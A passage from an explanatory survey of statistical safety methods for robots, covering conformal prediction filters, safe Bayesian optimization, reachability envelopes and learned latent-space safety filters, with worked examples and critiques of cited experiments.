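A conformal region can also be used in a safety filter for an existing policy. Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, started with a policy that had learned to steer through a crowd by trial and error in simulation but sometimes collided. They predicted the other agents' paths seven steps (0.7 seconds) ahead and calibrated the regions on 1,000 recordings with a miscoverage rate of 1%. A second neural network then learned to stay close to the policy's planned path while keeping out of the regions.

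They tested the filter on 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents. Collisions fell from 49 to 10, and runs that timed out fell from 14 to 8. The average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds. They also added a filter to ORCA, a cautious hand-written method that rarely collided but often got stuck. Its timeouts fell from 27 to 15, while its collisions went from 3 to 2, too small a change to mean much.

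To see what conformal prediction contributed, Strawn and colleagues built a version of the first filter that assumed errors follow a bell curve. Its regions contained the agents 100% of the time, compared with 99% for the conformal regions, but they were larger, and the robot took 10.1 seconds to reach its goal. At least in this simulator, assuming a bell curve made the robot more cautious than the 1% target required.

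Ten collisions in 1,000 runs is exactly 1%, the chosen rate, but the match is partly luck. A run lasted about 80 steps, and dividing the 1% among them would take at least 7,999 calibration recordings; 1,000 are enough for only ten. The calibration can therefore support a claim about the next seven steps but not about a whole run. The learned filter may also fail to keep the robot out of the regions, and Strawn and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect learning can break the guarantee.

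### Shadows around uncertain obstacles

A chair doesn't walk, but a robot may still misjudge where it is. Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, dealt with this using shadows. An ε-shadow is a region S that contains the whole obstacle O with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

P(O ⊆ S) ≥ 1 − ε

If the robot's path stays out of the shadow, the chance of hitting the obstacle is at most ε. Avoiding only the points that are individually likely to be occupied does not guarantee this. If a box is equally likely to be in any of ten separate places along a wall, each place has a 90% chance of being empty, but a robot that drives through all ten is certain to hit the box.

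To compute shadows, Axelrod and colleagues assumed that obstacles have flat faces and that the errors in each face's estimated position and tilt follow a bell curve. For several obstacles, they added up the probabilities that each one lies partly outside its shadow. Their algorithm enlarges each shadow until it almost touches the path, so a distant cupboard gets an enormous shadow and has only a tiny probability of lying partly outside it. If every obstacle were given an equal share of the permitted risk instead, the cupboard would use up as much of it as a chair beside the path.

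In one example, Axelrod and colleagues certified a path with a collision probability of at most 2.2 in 100,000, using six geometric checks per obstacle. Conformal prediction would need more than 45,000 calibration cases to give any finite distance at that level. The bell-curve assumption makes it possible to certify such small probabilities without that many cases, but it has to hold far out in the tails, where there are few measurements to check it against.

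### Calibrating an object detector

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calibrates a neural network that draws boxes around objects, and the calibration does not assume a bell curve. The robot had to cross a room full of chairs without touching any.

The detector's errors depend on where the robot stands, which in turn depends on the boxes. If engineers record errors along the robot's usual routes and then enlarge the boxes, the robot takes different routes and sees the chairs from new angles, so the recorded errors may no longer be representative.

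Dixit and colleagues avoided this by giving each room a single score. They built 400 simulated rooms with one to five chairs each and ran the detector from 2,000 positions. A room's score was the smallest enlargement of the detector's boxes that would cover every visible chair from every position. This is whole-path scoring with positions in place of time steps. For a target of 85%, calibration gave an enlargement of 0.73 m on every side. That figure includes an adjustment that makes the 85% claim hold with 99% confidence for the one set of rooms they had.

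An extra 0.73 m around each chair leaves the robot a lane of only about 0.4 m in a gap 1.8 m wide. But the enlarged boxes should contain the chairs from all positions at once, so the robot needs to avoid only the space where the boxes from all its views so far overlap. This space shrinks as the robot walks. The planner then applies the physics of the previous section to the remaining occupied space and avoids any state from which a collision would be inevitable.

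Dixit and colleagues tested a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, in 30 rooms with chairs that the detector had not seen in training or calibration. The robot was safe in 90% of the rooms. For comparison, they also calibrated the same detector on its average errors over positions, which enlarged its boxes by only 2 cm. With those boxes, the robot mistook part of a chair for free space in every room and hit a chair in half of them.

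The comparison is convincing, but the 90% result is weaker evidence for the 85% claim. A robot that was safe in only 80% of rooms would have about a one-in-eight chance of doing at least this well in 30 rooms. The real rooms also had four to eight chairs, more than most of the simulated ones, so the two sets were not exchangeable. The method worked anyway, which is encouraging.

Engineers have to decide how many rooms to use for improving the detector and how many for calibrating it. In simulation, Dixit and colleagues used 200 of the 400 rooms to retrain the detector and 200 to calibrate it. The enlargement was 0.64 m, and the robot reached its goal in 94% of rooms. With 300 rooms for retraining and 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 m, and the robot reached its goal in 76% of rooms.

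### From boxes to whole maps

Boxes describe a room only crudely, and many robots instead use a distance field, which gives the distance from every point to the nearest obstacle. Dixit and colleagues point out that their method extends to such maps, because it needs only one number that enlarges the occupied space. Each room's score could be the field's largest overestimate of the true distance anywhere in the room. The engineers would take the score at the appropriate rank and subtract it from the whole field.

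If the whole map shares one safety margin, a single badly mapped corner reduces the free space everywhere. *KEPT* (2026) instead calibrates its keep-out regions for each cell of the map. This can leave more room where the map is good, but a guarantee for a typical cell does not automatically extend to a route. If each cell has a 95% probability of being right, a route through 40 cells crosses two wrong ones on average. *KEPT* also notes that most earlier planners do not account for the braking distance to a region whose border moves as the robot updates its map.

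The ellipsoid around the obstacle in the sponge task could be calibrated too. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) scores an estimated ellipsoid by the smallest factor by which it must grow to cover all the measured points of the real obstacle. A safety controller then uses the enlarged ellipsoid.

### Calibrating the safety margin itself

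A circle around a predicted position treats errors in all directions alike. If a person unexpectedly turns away from the robot, the prediction error can increase C even though nobody is in danger. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) also observes that a large prediction error need not mean a large risk. In its stricter collision-avoidance test, two existing methods left the robot with no acceptable manoeuvre, while the proposed methods found some.

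Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) calibrated the condition in a control barrier function in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*. Whether an action satisfies this condition depends on what the person does next, which the robot can only predict. They calculated the condition with both the predicted and the actual movement, and used the difference as the error. The filter then accepts an action only if the predicted condition holds by a margin of at least λ.

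They chose λ by conformal risk control, a method related to conformal prediction that limits an average loss instead of the probability of a miss. The loss is the amount by which the error exceeds λ, or zero if it does not. Their method picks the smallest λ that keeps the average loss below their chosen limit of 0.01. They then trained a neural network to estimate λ from the current situation, so that the filter is stricter when a person is hard to predict.

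They simulated crowds with a model of human movement trained on recordings of real pedestrians, and ran 500 trials with each filter.

| Filter | Collisions | Safety violations | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for prediction errors | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Learned margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The learned margin gave the best compromise by far. The fixed margin was so strict that the robot usually failed to reach its goal, and the robot still collided more often than with the learned margin. In a simpler test, one person came straight towards the robot. There were no collisions in 100 runs with the fixed margin and two with the learned one, but the robot reached its goal in 14% of runs with the fixed margin and 78% with the learned one.

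Gonzales and colleagues aimed for a 99% probability of safety and admit that the robot fell slightly short. They attribute this to the network's imperfect estimates of λ. The algorithm they describe also leaves out a margin that their theorem requires, which may be another reason. An average loss of at most 0.01 means that a loss above 1 has a probability of at most 1%, but smaller losses can be much more common. The theorem therefore requires the filter to add at least 1 to λ for a 99% probability of safety. For a robot and a person who are both standing still, this margin alone would raise the minimum distance from 1 m to about 1.4 m.

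The 99% also applies to a single time step, so even a filter that met the target could have a violation in more than half of the 80-step runs with one person.

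## How is an envelope estimated when the robot's own motion is uncertain?

The braking formula needs a figure for the brakes, and in practice that figure changes. Floors get wet, brake pads wear down, and a cart full of laundry takes longer to stop than an empty one. Arms have the same problem with friction in their joints and with whatever the gripper is holding. Engineers can therefore split the robot's next state into two parts:

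next state = the model's prediction + the model's error

The envelope must leave room for error in the robot's motion. If the worst-case error is unknown, the margin has to be estimated from data.

Collecting those data is harder than recording pedestrians, who walk down a corridor whether or not a robot is there. To find out how a cart brakes at 2 m/s, somebody has to drive it at that speed and risk a collision. Methods based on Gaussian processes address this risk by choosing each test so that the robot stays safe while it learns. Conformal methods start from previously recorded runs.

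### A mean and a spread

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from a few measurements. For every setting, it gives a mean μ (the best estimate) and a standard deviation σ, which is small near tested settings and large far from them. Before the first test, the engineers choose a prior, which specifies the results they expect and how similar the results at two settings should be.

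The mean μ and the spread σ define a band, μ ± βσ, where β sets the width. The robot tries a setting only if the whole band is safe. If the measured quantity is a distance that must not fall below zero, the rule is μ − βσ ≥ 0.

Suppose a loaded cart starts to brake one metre from a wall. The setting is its speed, and the engineers measure the distance left when it stops. The brakes achieve 1.5 m/s², so the cart would reach the wall at any speed above 1.73 m/s, but the engineers don't know this. They know only that 0.5 m/s is safe. Their prior has a mean of zero and a spread of 0.5 m at every speed, and the correlation between the results at two speeds that differ by d is r = e^(−d/2). If the cart stopped y metres from the wall at the highest speed tested so far, the prediction for a speed that is higher by d is

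μ = r × y and σ = 0.5 × √(1 − r²)

This leaves out measurement noise. At 0.5 m/s, the cart stops 0.92 m from the wall. With β = 2, the band for 1.1 m/s then runs from 0.01 m to 1.35 m, so the cart may try that speed. The band for 1.2 m/s starts at −0.06 m, so the cart may not try that speed yet.

| Speed tested | Distance left | Highest speed now allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m/s | 0.92 m | 1.10 m/s |
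| 1.10 m/s | 0.60 m | 1.40 m/s |
| 1.40 m/s | 0.35 m | 1.51 m/s |
| 1.50 m/s | 0.25 m | 1.56 m/s |

Each test enlarges the safe set, but the steps shrink along with the remaining distance, so the search approaches 1.73 m/s without passing it. The search could not have started without the known safe speed, because before the first test the band runs from −1 m to 1 m at every speed, and the rule allows no speed with that band.

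### From settings to states

The SafeOpt algorithm uses this rule to tune robots. It considers only settings in the safe set that might be the best or might enlarge the set, and tests the one with the widest band. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to cases where safety and performance are measured separately, and used it to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The separation matters because a controller can follow its path closely on average and still occasionally overshoot badly.

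SafeOpt reduces each test to a single number and does not model what happens during it. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) instead used a Gaussian process to model the error in the robot's equations of motion, and looked for a set of states that the robot would never leave. They used a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the goal state and positive elsewhere. If every step lowers it, the robot ends up at the goal, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Because the next state is uncertain, they required a decrease even for the worst next state within the confidence band. The envelope is the largest region, bounded by a single value of the Lyapunov function, in which every state passes this check. The robot takes its next measurement at the state in the envelope where the band is widest,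 and the envelope grows as the band narrows.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright, with a motor too weak to right it once it tipped too far. The engineers' model assumed too small a mass and no friction, so the first policy worked only near the upright position. After 50 measurements, the envelope was much larger and still lay inside the true safe region. The pendulum never fell during learning. However, the pendulum has only two state variables, and the method checks a grid of states, so it is as hard to extend to systems with many state variables as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

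### Reaching a second safe region

SafeOpt can only extend the safe region in which it starts. For example, a controller might keep the pendulum up with a gain below 0.4 or above 0.6 but let it fall in between. A search that starts at 0.3 will never find the upper region, even if the best setting is there.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, got around this by interrupting tests that were going wrong. Their algorithm works in three stages:

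1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting position until it finds nothing more to gain.
2. It varies the starting position as well, and so learns from which states each known setting can keep the robot safe.
3. It tries settings from anywhere in the range, including ones that may be unsafe. If the robot gets close to the border of the states it can recover from, a known setting takes over as the fallback controller.

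When a risky setting completes a run without an interruption, it becomes the starting point for a new round of SafeOpt.

GoSafe tuned two gains on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm, to keep the pole upright. It began the wider search after 20 tests in the first stage and 100 in the second, and the fallback controller cut most of the wider search's tests short. The search found a second safe region with a slightly better setting than any in the first. The pole never dropped in several runs of the whole procedure. A comparison method that discourages failures but allows them found a similar setting after 28 tests in one run and 18 in another, but it dropped the pole 10 times in the first run and 7 in the second. That method might be the better choice for a cheap pendulum, but on a humanoid the failures would be too expensive to justify saving a hundred tests.

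### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

The band's reliability depends on the prior. If the engineers had expected results at different speeds to be more alike, with r = e^(−d/5), the rule would have allowed 2 m/s after the first test. The cart needs 1.33 m to stop from that speed, so it would have hit the wall at about 1 m/s.

The theory also requires an upper bound on the function's norm, a single number that Gaussian-process methods use to measure smoothness. The norm is larger for functions that bend more sharply or more often. The proofs set β to this bound plus an allowance for measurement noise, so that the band contains the whole function throughout the search with the chosen probability. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a bound can make the search overly cautious and too low a bound can make it unsafe.

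Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured the effect of a wrong bound on a function's norm. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a computer-generated function with a norm of 10. Their 99% safety target allows about 100 of those runs to test an unsafe setting. None did with the correct bound, but 1,338 did with a bound of 2.5, and 2,862 did when β was fixed at 2. A very large bound doesn't help either, because the band becomes so wide that the search stops.

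Nobody seems to know how to find the right bound for a real robot. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, write that engineers cannot at present derive it from what they usually know about a machine. Every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb. The pendulum experiments did so too. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2, which they say gives a high probability for each state separately but not for all states together, and Baumann and colleagues fixed it at 3. The pole never dropped, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain this result because the experiments did not use the theoretical β.

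Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety on a limit to the function's slope instead. If a test gave the result y, the measurement error is at most E, and the result can fall by at most L per unit of change in the setting, then a new setting at distance d is safe if

y − E − L × d ≥ 0

For the cart, suppose that each extra 0.1 m/s reduces the margin by at most 15 cm and that measurements are accurate to 2 cm. The first test left 92 cm, of which 90 cm are certain. That is enough for six steps of 0.1 m/s, so the rule allows 1.1 m/s, the same as the Gaussian process did. The Gaussian process still helps to choose the next test, but a bad prior can now only waste time. An engineer can often work out a slope limit from physics, though the guarantee fails if that limit is wrong. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) also relies on a slope limit,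 and tests its method on a real Franka arm that has to reach a point without hitting an obstacle. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) still uses the norm but estimates it from the data, with a proof that the resulting search is safe.

A safe starting point is usually easier to find, because slow or gentle settings tend to be safe. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, used this for a robot arm that had learned its task in simulation. The arm starts with a low limit on its motor torques. The program measures how often the arm breaks a safety rule, and sets the limit so that

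violation rate × torque limit ≤ accepted damage

Held and colleagues assume that damage is proportional to torque, so if a violation rate of 10% permits a torque limit of 5 newton metres, a rate of 2.5% permits 20. This assumption is crude, but it doesn't require a smooth function. Before each change, the program adds an allowance for violations that the higher limit or the updated policy might cause.

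### Predicting several steps ahead

A band for the next state is not enough for a robot that needs a second or two to stop, because prediction errors build up over time. If a model overestimates a cart's deceleration by 0.1 m/s², the predicted position is 5 cm off after one second and 20 cm off after two. Errors can be worse for a balancing pole, since a small error in its angle changes how it falls.

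One method encloses the robot's next state in a region, then pushes the whole region through the model and adds a new margin for error at each step. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues did this in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using Gaussian-process bands on a simulated cart with a pole. The region can grow quickly because the method allows for an unfavourable error at every step, even though real errors partly cancel out.

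In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) avoid adding up these margins. They train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action, then feed its predictions back in to get a whole path. For each number of steps ahead, they compare the predicted state with the state the robot actually reached, and use conformal prediction to turn these errors into an interval. The intervals still widen if the errors grow, but only as much as the recorded errors require. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) similarly calibrates the gap between a model's path and the real one.

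To check a policy, Ma and colleagues draw N new starting states at random and predict a path from each. A start passes if none of the regions along its path touches the failure set. If a share p of the starts pass, their theorem puts the probability that the robot stays safe over all the steps at no less than

(p − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

The square-root term accounts for chance in the choice of starts. With the paper's values of N = 2,000, α = 10% and δ = 5%, it comes to 0.03. Even if every start passes, the formula gives only 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. A stronger claim would need a smaller α, which makes the regions larger.

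The theorem also assumes that the 90% coverage holds for every starting state, but conformal prediction provides it only on average over starts. This matters most when few starts pass the check. If only half pass, and all the misses are in that half, the regions fail for 20% of the starts that passed.

### Training a policy that is easy to verify

Ma and colleagues also trained policies to pass this check. The training rewards the policy for performing its task and penalises it if the regions come too close to the failure set. It starts by predicting a few steps ahead and extends the prediction as the policy improves. They compared this method with five existing training methods in seven simulated settings, including a car in a lane, two kinds of drone and a cart with a pole. Each used 1,000 calibration runs.

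For the cart and pole, the check gave the new method a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, but gave no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps for any existing method. Two existing methods did as well as the new one in the basic drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to hover roughly in place and rarely made progress towards their goal. In some other tasks, existing methods earned higher rewards but were much less safe.

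The method needs a complete view of the state, which a robot that senses its surroundings only through a camera doesn't have. Ma and colleagues name this requirement as the main open problem. The calibration also measures errors under one particular policy, so developers who retrain the policy every week would need new calibration runs every week, which loses one advantage of a separate safety component.

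### A guarantee for the set actually computed

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this dependence on the policy. It also replaces the usual conformal guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets, with one for the specific envelope the engineer has computed.

Their method fits a simple linear model to some recorded runs. For each calibration run, it starts the model in the true initial state, gives it the commands that the controller actually sent, and never corrects it along the way. As in whole-path scoring for pedestrians, the score is the largest error in the run relative to its typical size:

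score = largest value of |actual − predicted| / typical error

The maximum covers all steps and all state variables. To build the envelope, the method computes every state the model could predict for any permitted start and any permitted commands. It then expands this set on all sides by the typical error times a threshold taken from the scores.

The threshold has to be high enough to allow for an unlucky calibration set. Suppose the aim is to cover 95% of new runs with 95% confidence. The largest of n scores is too low only if all n runs were among the easiest 95%, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability first drops below 5% at n = 59, so the method needs at least 59 runs. With 100 runs, it can use the second-largest score, while ordinary conformal prediction would use the fifth-largest.

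Huang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the calibration 1,000 times with 100 runs each. The ordinary threshold covered less than 95% of new runs in 44.2% of the repetitions. Their higher threshold did so in 3.7%, but it made the final region 27% larger by volume. With 5,000 calibration runs, the region was 3% larger.

The main tests used a made-up linear system with five state variables, over five steps of 0.05 seconds. They compared the conformal method with a worst-case method that was given the true limits of the noise. The worst-case method's final region was 2.6 times as large as the conformal region under one kind of noise and 47 million times as large under another. In the second case, the worst-case region grew by a factor of about three million between the first step and the fifth, because uncertainty about the model enlarged it at every step, while the conformal region grew by a factor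 of 2.2. The conformal region has to contain only 95% of runs, whereas the worst-case region has to contain all of them.

The researchers also changed the controller after calibration. In the hardest test, each run started at a corner of the permitted region and used an extreme command throughout. The envelope still contained nearly all runs, while a simpler method, which draws a box around the states in the recordings, contained only 11% of the runs. A new controller takes the system to new states, but it affects the prediction error only through flaws in the model, and here the model was good. The envelope had about six times the volume of the box, which made it roughly 40% wider in each direction. To extend the formal guarantee to a new controller, engineers need a limit on the model's error, which the method does not yet estimate from data.

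A second example used a nonlinear system with two state variables and no finite limit on its slope, so methods that need such a limit don't apply. With a separate linear model for each time step, the envelope contained 99.96% of runs. Neither example involved a robot, and a quarter of a second is less than most robots need to stop.

### What each approach takes for granted

| | Gaussian-process search | Ma and colleagues | Huang, Zhang and colleagues |
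|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the motion | A smoothness bound and a suitable prior | A complete view of the state | Ranges of permitted starts and commands |
| Data | One test at a time, from a safe start | Recorded runs with the policy being checked | At least 59 independent runs for 95% coverage with 95% confidence |
| What the probability covers | All tests during the search | A set number of steps from a random start | A set number of steps, for the envelope actually computed |
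| After a change of policy | The search can test new settings safely | New calibration runs | The same envelope with an extra margin, if the model's error has a known limit |

The conformal methods replace the smoothness bound with recordings, but their guarantee covers only the next run, with the chosen probability. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that such a region may be far from the full set of states the robot could reach. The recordings are also hard to collect on a real humanoid, which can't fall a thousand times without damage as a simulated pole can. If engineers calibrate in a simulator instead, the intervals cover the difference between the model and the simulator but not between the simulator and the robot. Engineers also can't simply calibrate with data from a Gaussian-process search, because the search chooses each test based on earlier results,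 so the tests are not exchangeable with the robot's later runs.

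## Can an envelope cover hazards that geometry does not describe?

The envelopes described so far depend on a quantity that an engineer can write down, usually a distance. But a robot arm can also fail without hitting anything. If it picks up an open bag of sweets by the closed end, the sweets fall out. A formula for this failure would need the position of every sweet and the stiffness of the bag, which a camera outside the bag cannot measure. A person watching a recording can still identify the frame in which the sweets are on the table.

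Such labels mark the failure set but not the doomed states that lead to it. Once the arm has yanked up the closed end of the bag, the sweets will fall whatever the arm does next, even if none has fallen out yet. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) train a latent safety filter on labelled recordings to estimate the doomed states.

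### From camera images to doomed states

Engineers build and use the filter as follows:

1. They train a world model on recordings of the robot. One network, the encoder, compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the code. Another predicts the next code from the current code and the robot's action. (Researchers call the code a latent representation, hence the filter's name.)
2. People mark the frames that show a failure. A classifier learns from these labels to give each code z a score ℓ(z), which is negative for failures and positive otherwise.
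3. A further network learns a value V(z), the lowest score that will occur if the robot does its best to avoid failure from now on.
4. While the robot works, the filter predicts the code that would follow each proposed action. If V for that code is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

The value function V follows the same rule as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, except that the classifier's score replaces the distance from the failure set and no opponent chooses the disturbances. A code can contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many for a grid, so the network approximates V by trial and error. The trials take place inside the world model, so they don't spill real sweets. They also produce the fallback controller, which looks for the action with the highest V.

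The world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee. They first tested it on a problem with a known answer, a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle. The filter, given only a camera image and the car's heading, misjudged 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for a learned filter given the car's true position. The fallback controller kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states in which a collision was still avoidable.

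In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one run, the value function dropped below zero at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier did not detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen over. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the toppling rate from 36% to 20%, and the arm lifted the green block in all the other runs. A rival filter based on the estimated risk of failure was hard to tune. With one threshold, 28% of runs ended in a toppling. A stricter threshold lowered this to 22% but left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

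### The bag of Skittles

In the hardware test, a Franka arm handled an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. The researchers marked the failures by hand.

They also needed a policy that would reliably make mistakes. They trained one on demonstrations in which the arm lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing fell out. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled some in 4 of 15, losing only one Skittle in three of those. The filter did not interfere with a well-trained policy, which lost one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

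The same filter also worked with a human operator. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end, slowed a sideways movement and did not interfere with a lift by the open end. These results are impressive for a hazard that nobody had to describe in a formula, but 15 runs is a small sample. A filter that let Skittles fall half the time would still do this well in about 6% of such tests.

### Confident predictions about unfamiliar states

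The filter can only prevent failures that its world model can predict. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model for the car on recordings without any right turns. The filter treated states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could have saved the car. This error restricted the car more than necessary, but errors can also lead the filter to allow unsafe actions.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the car never entered a forbidden area in the recordings. When the world model predicted a drive into this area, it showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere, so the filter had no basis for rejecting the drive. World models often produce familiar-looking predictions for unfamiliar situations, so the mistake cannot be detected from the predicted code.

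The fallback controller can make this worse. It picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it may choose an unfamiliar action because the world model overestimates its value.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

Seo and colleagues address this with a filter called UNISafe. Alongside the world model, they train five small networks (ten for the car) to predict the next code. The networks start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree where the recordings contain many similar cases and to disagree elsewhere.

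Some situations are unpredictable even with plenty of data. If a block is equally likely to fall left or right, all five networks may correctly report this, and the situation is still familiar. UNISafe therefore measures

u = uncertainty of the combined prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

In the example, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If some networks assign a high probability to the block falling left and the others assign a high probability to it falling right, u is large.

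Conformal prediction sets the limit on u. Each held-out recording's score is the value that all but a small share of its u values stay below. The limit is the score whose rank ensures, with a chosen probability, that u rarely exceeds the limit in a new recording of the same kind. This guarantee restricts false alarms in familiar conditions but not missed hazards, because the researchers cannot calibrate on situations they have never recorded.

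UNISafe then replaces the classifier's score with

min { ℓ(z), κ × (limit − u) }

where κ (kappa) is a positive constant that puts the two terms on a similar scale. The score is now negative if the classifier finds a failure or if the networks disagree too much. Since the value function uses this score, the robot also avoids states from which it could no longer get back to familiar ones.

In a test with the car, UNISafe was trained on 1,000 runs that never entered the forbidden area. It correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. With the calibrated limit raised by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states. An engineer would have had trouble guessing the right limit.

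They then had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without bringing down the top one, from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without a limit on u | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

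The last row shows why the subtraction in u is useful. Without it, the failure rate was slightly lower, but the arm left more than a quarter of its tasks unfinished.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real Franka arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without making it collapse. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary latent filter.

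### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

One objection to UNISafe is that many new things are harmless. The Skittles filter was trained only with a red bag on a wooden table, yet it also prevented spills with green and purple bags and with a black cloth on the table. A filter that rejects everything new might have stopped the arm needlessly in these cases. UNISafe overrides far more actions than the ordinary filter, which could become a serious nuisance in homes, where every kitchen is different.

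The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on bags of M&M's, which are stiffer than Skittles bags, and it failed to prevent spills with the Classic and Peanut varieties. With the Classic bag, it intervened before the spill but too late to stop it. They suspect that the encoder represented the bags as similar objects and that the world model could not predict that they would move differently.

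UNISafe might not catch this either. If the new bag gets nearly the same code as the old one, all the networks may make the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even where u is low. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state. If it starts somewhere unfamiliar, the robot may have no trustworthy action to fall back on.

### Limiting missed alarms

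UNISafe's calibration limits false alarms, but for safety the missed ones matter more. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, showed how to limit these by calibrating only on unsafe cases. Their warning system gives each case a danger score, which for a car could depend on the predicted distance to the nearest other car. Ranking the scores of the recorded unsafe cases then gives an alarm threshold for which

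P(alarm | the situation is unsafe) ≥ 1 − ε

A poor danger score only causes more false alarms. For ε = 5%, Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 unsafe cases instead of the minimum of 19, to keep false alarms down. They compare this with a standard statistical bound, which would need about 600 cases to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ranking method in the previous section can support the same claim with 59 cases. But needing about 30 cases instead of 59 is still useful when every case is a near-accident.

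The guarantee applies to one dangerous situation at a time. That may be enough for a driver who rarely encounters one, but the owner of a large fleet also has to worry about many alarms failing together. Luo and colleagues found that missed alarms were not strongly correlated in two sets of real driving data.

### A person who stops the bad runs

Their system still needs a definition of "unsafe" and a danger score. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, get both from a person who watches the robot, usually in simulation, and stops a run when it looks unsafe. The last state of each stopped run is an error state. The danger score of any other state is

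squared distance to the nearest error state − squared distance to the nearest safe state

so a low score means that the state resembles past errors. To find the threshold, the method scores each error state against the other error states and takes the result at the usual conformal rank, which is the 21st smallest for 25 error states and ε = 20%. The suspected region contains every state that scores no higher than this threshold.

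Ordinary split conformal prediction needs separate calibration data, but this method can reuse its collection of error states for calibration. Adding a new error state can shorten the distances from the old states to their nearest neighbours but never lengthen them, so a threshold calculated without the new state is never too small.

The guarantee also covers a whole run without dividing ε among the time steps, because each bad run has one state at which the person would have stopped it. If the region contains that state, the alarm goes off no later than the person would have reacted. The person must therefore stop the runs early enough for the robot to recover.

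Feldman and colleagues then used the region to change how a simulated quadcopter flew. Its planner had no information about four obstacles, and it crashed in 52% of flights. Forbidding the region reduced the crash rate only to 32%, because the quadcopter took different routes and hit the obstacles' corners, where it had made few errors before. The crash rate fell to 14%, over 50 flights, when the quadcopter kept its original planner and switched to a backup only if the planned path entered the region. The backup steered it towards the nearest recorded safe flight.

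If every alarm led to a successful rescue, the expected crash rate would be the original rate times ε, or 52% × 10% = 5.2%. In a larger comparison with 500 flights at each ε, the crash rates were close to this product. The product is only a rule of thumb because the theorem covers the alarm but not the rescue.

For the real quadcopter, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights through a digital copy of the test room and flagged 52 in which the quadcopter passed too close to a table, went through a ladder or came too near a gate. The researchers chose ε = 9.6%, which gives an expected failure rate of about 5%. They then flew the real quadcopter 30 times, five on each of six routes. It passed higher above the table and no longer went through the ladder. In one flight, the danger measure rose sharply as the quadcopter headed for the ladder, but the quadcopter then turned away.

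Feldman and colleagues do not give a failure rate for these 30 flights. Even if none of them failed, that result would have a 21% chance of occurring with a quadcopter that fails 5% of the time.

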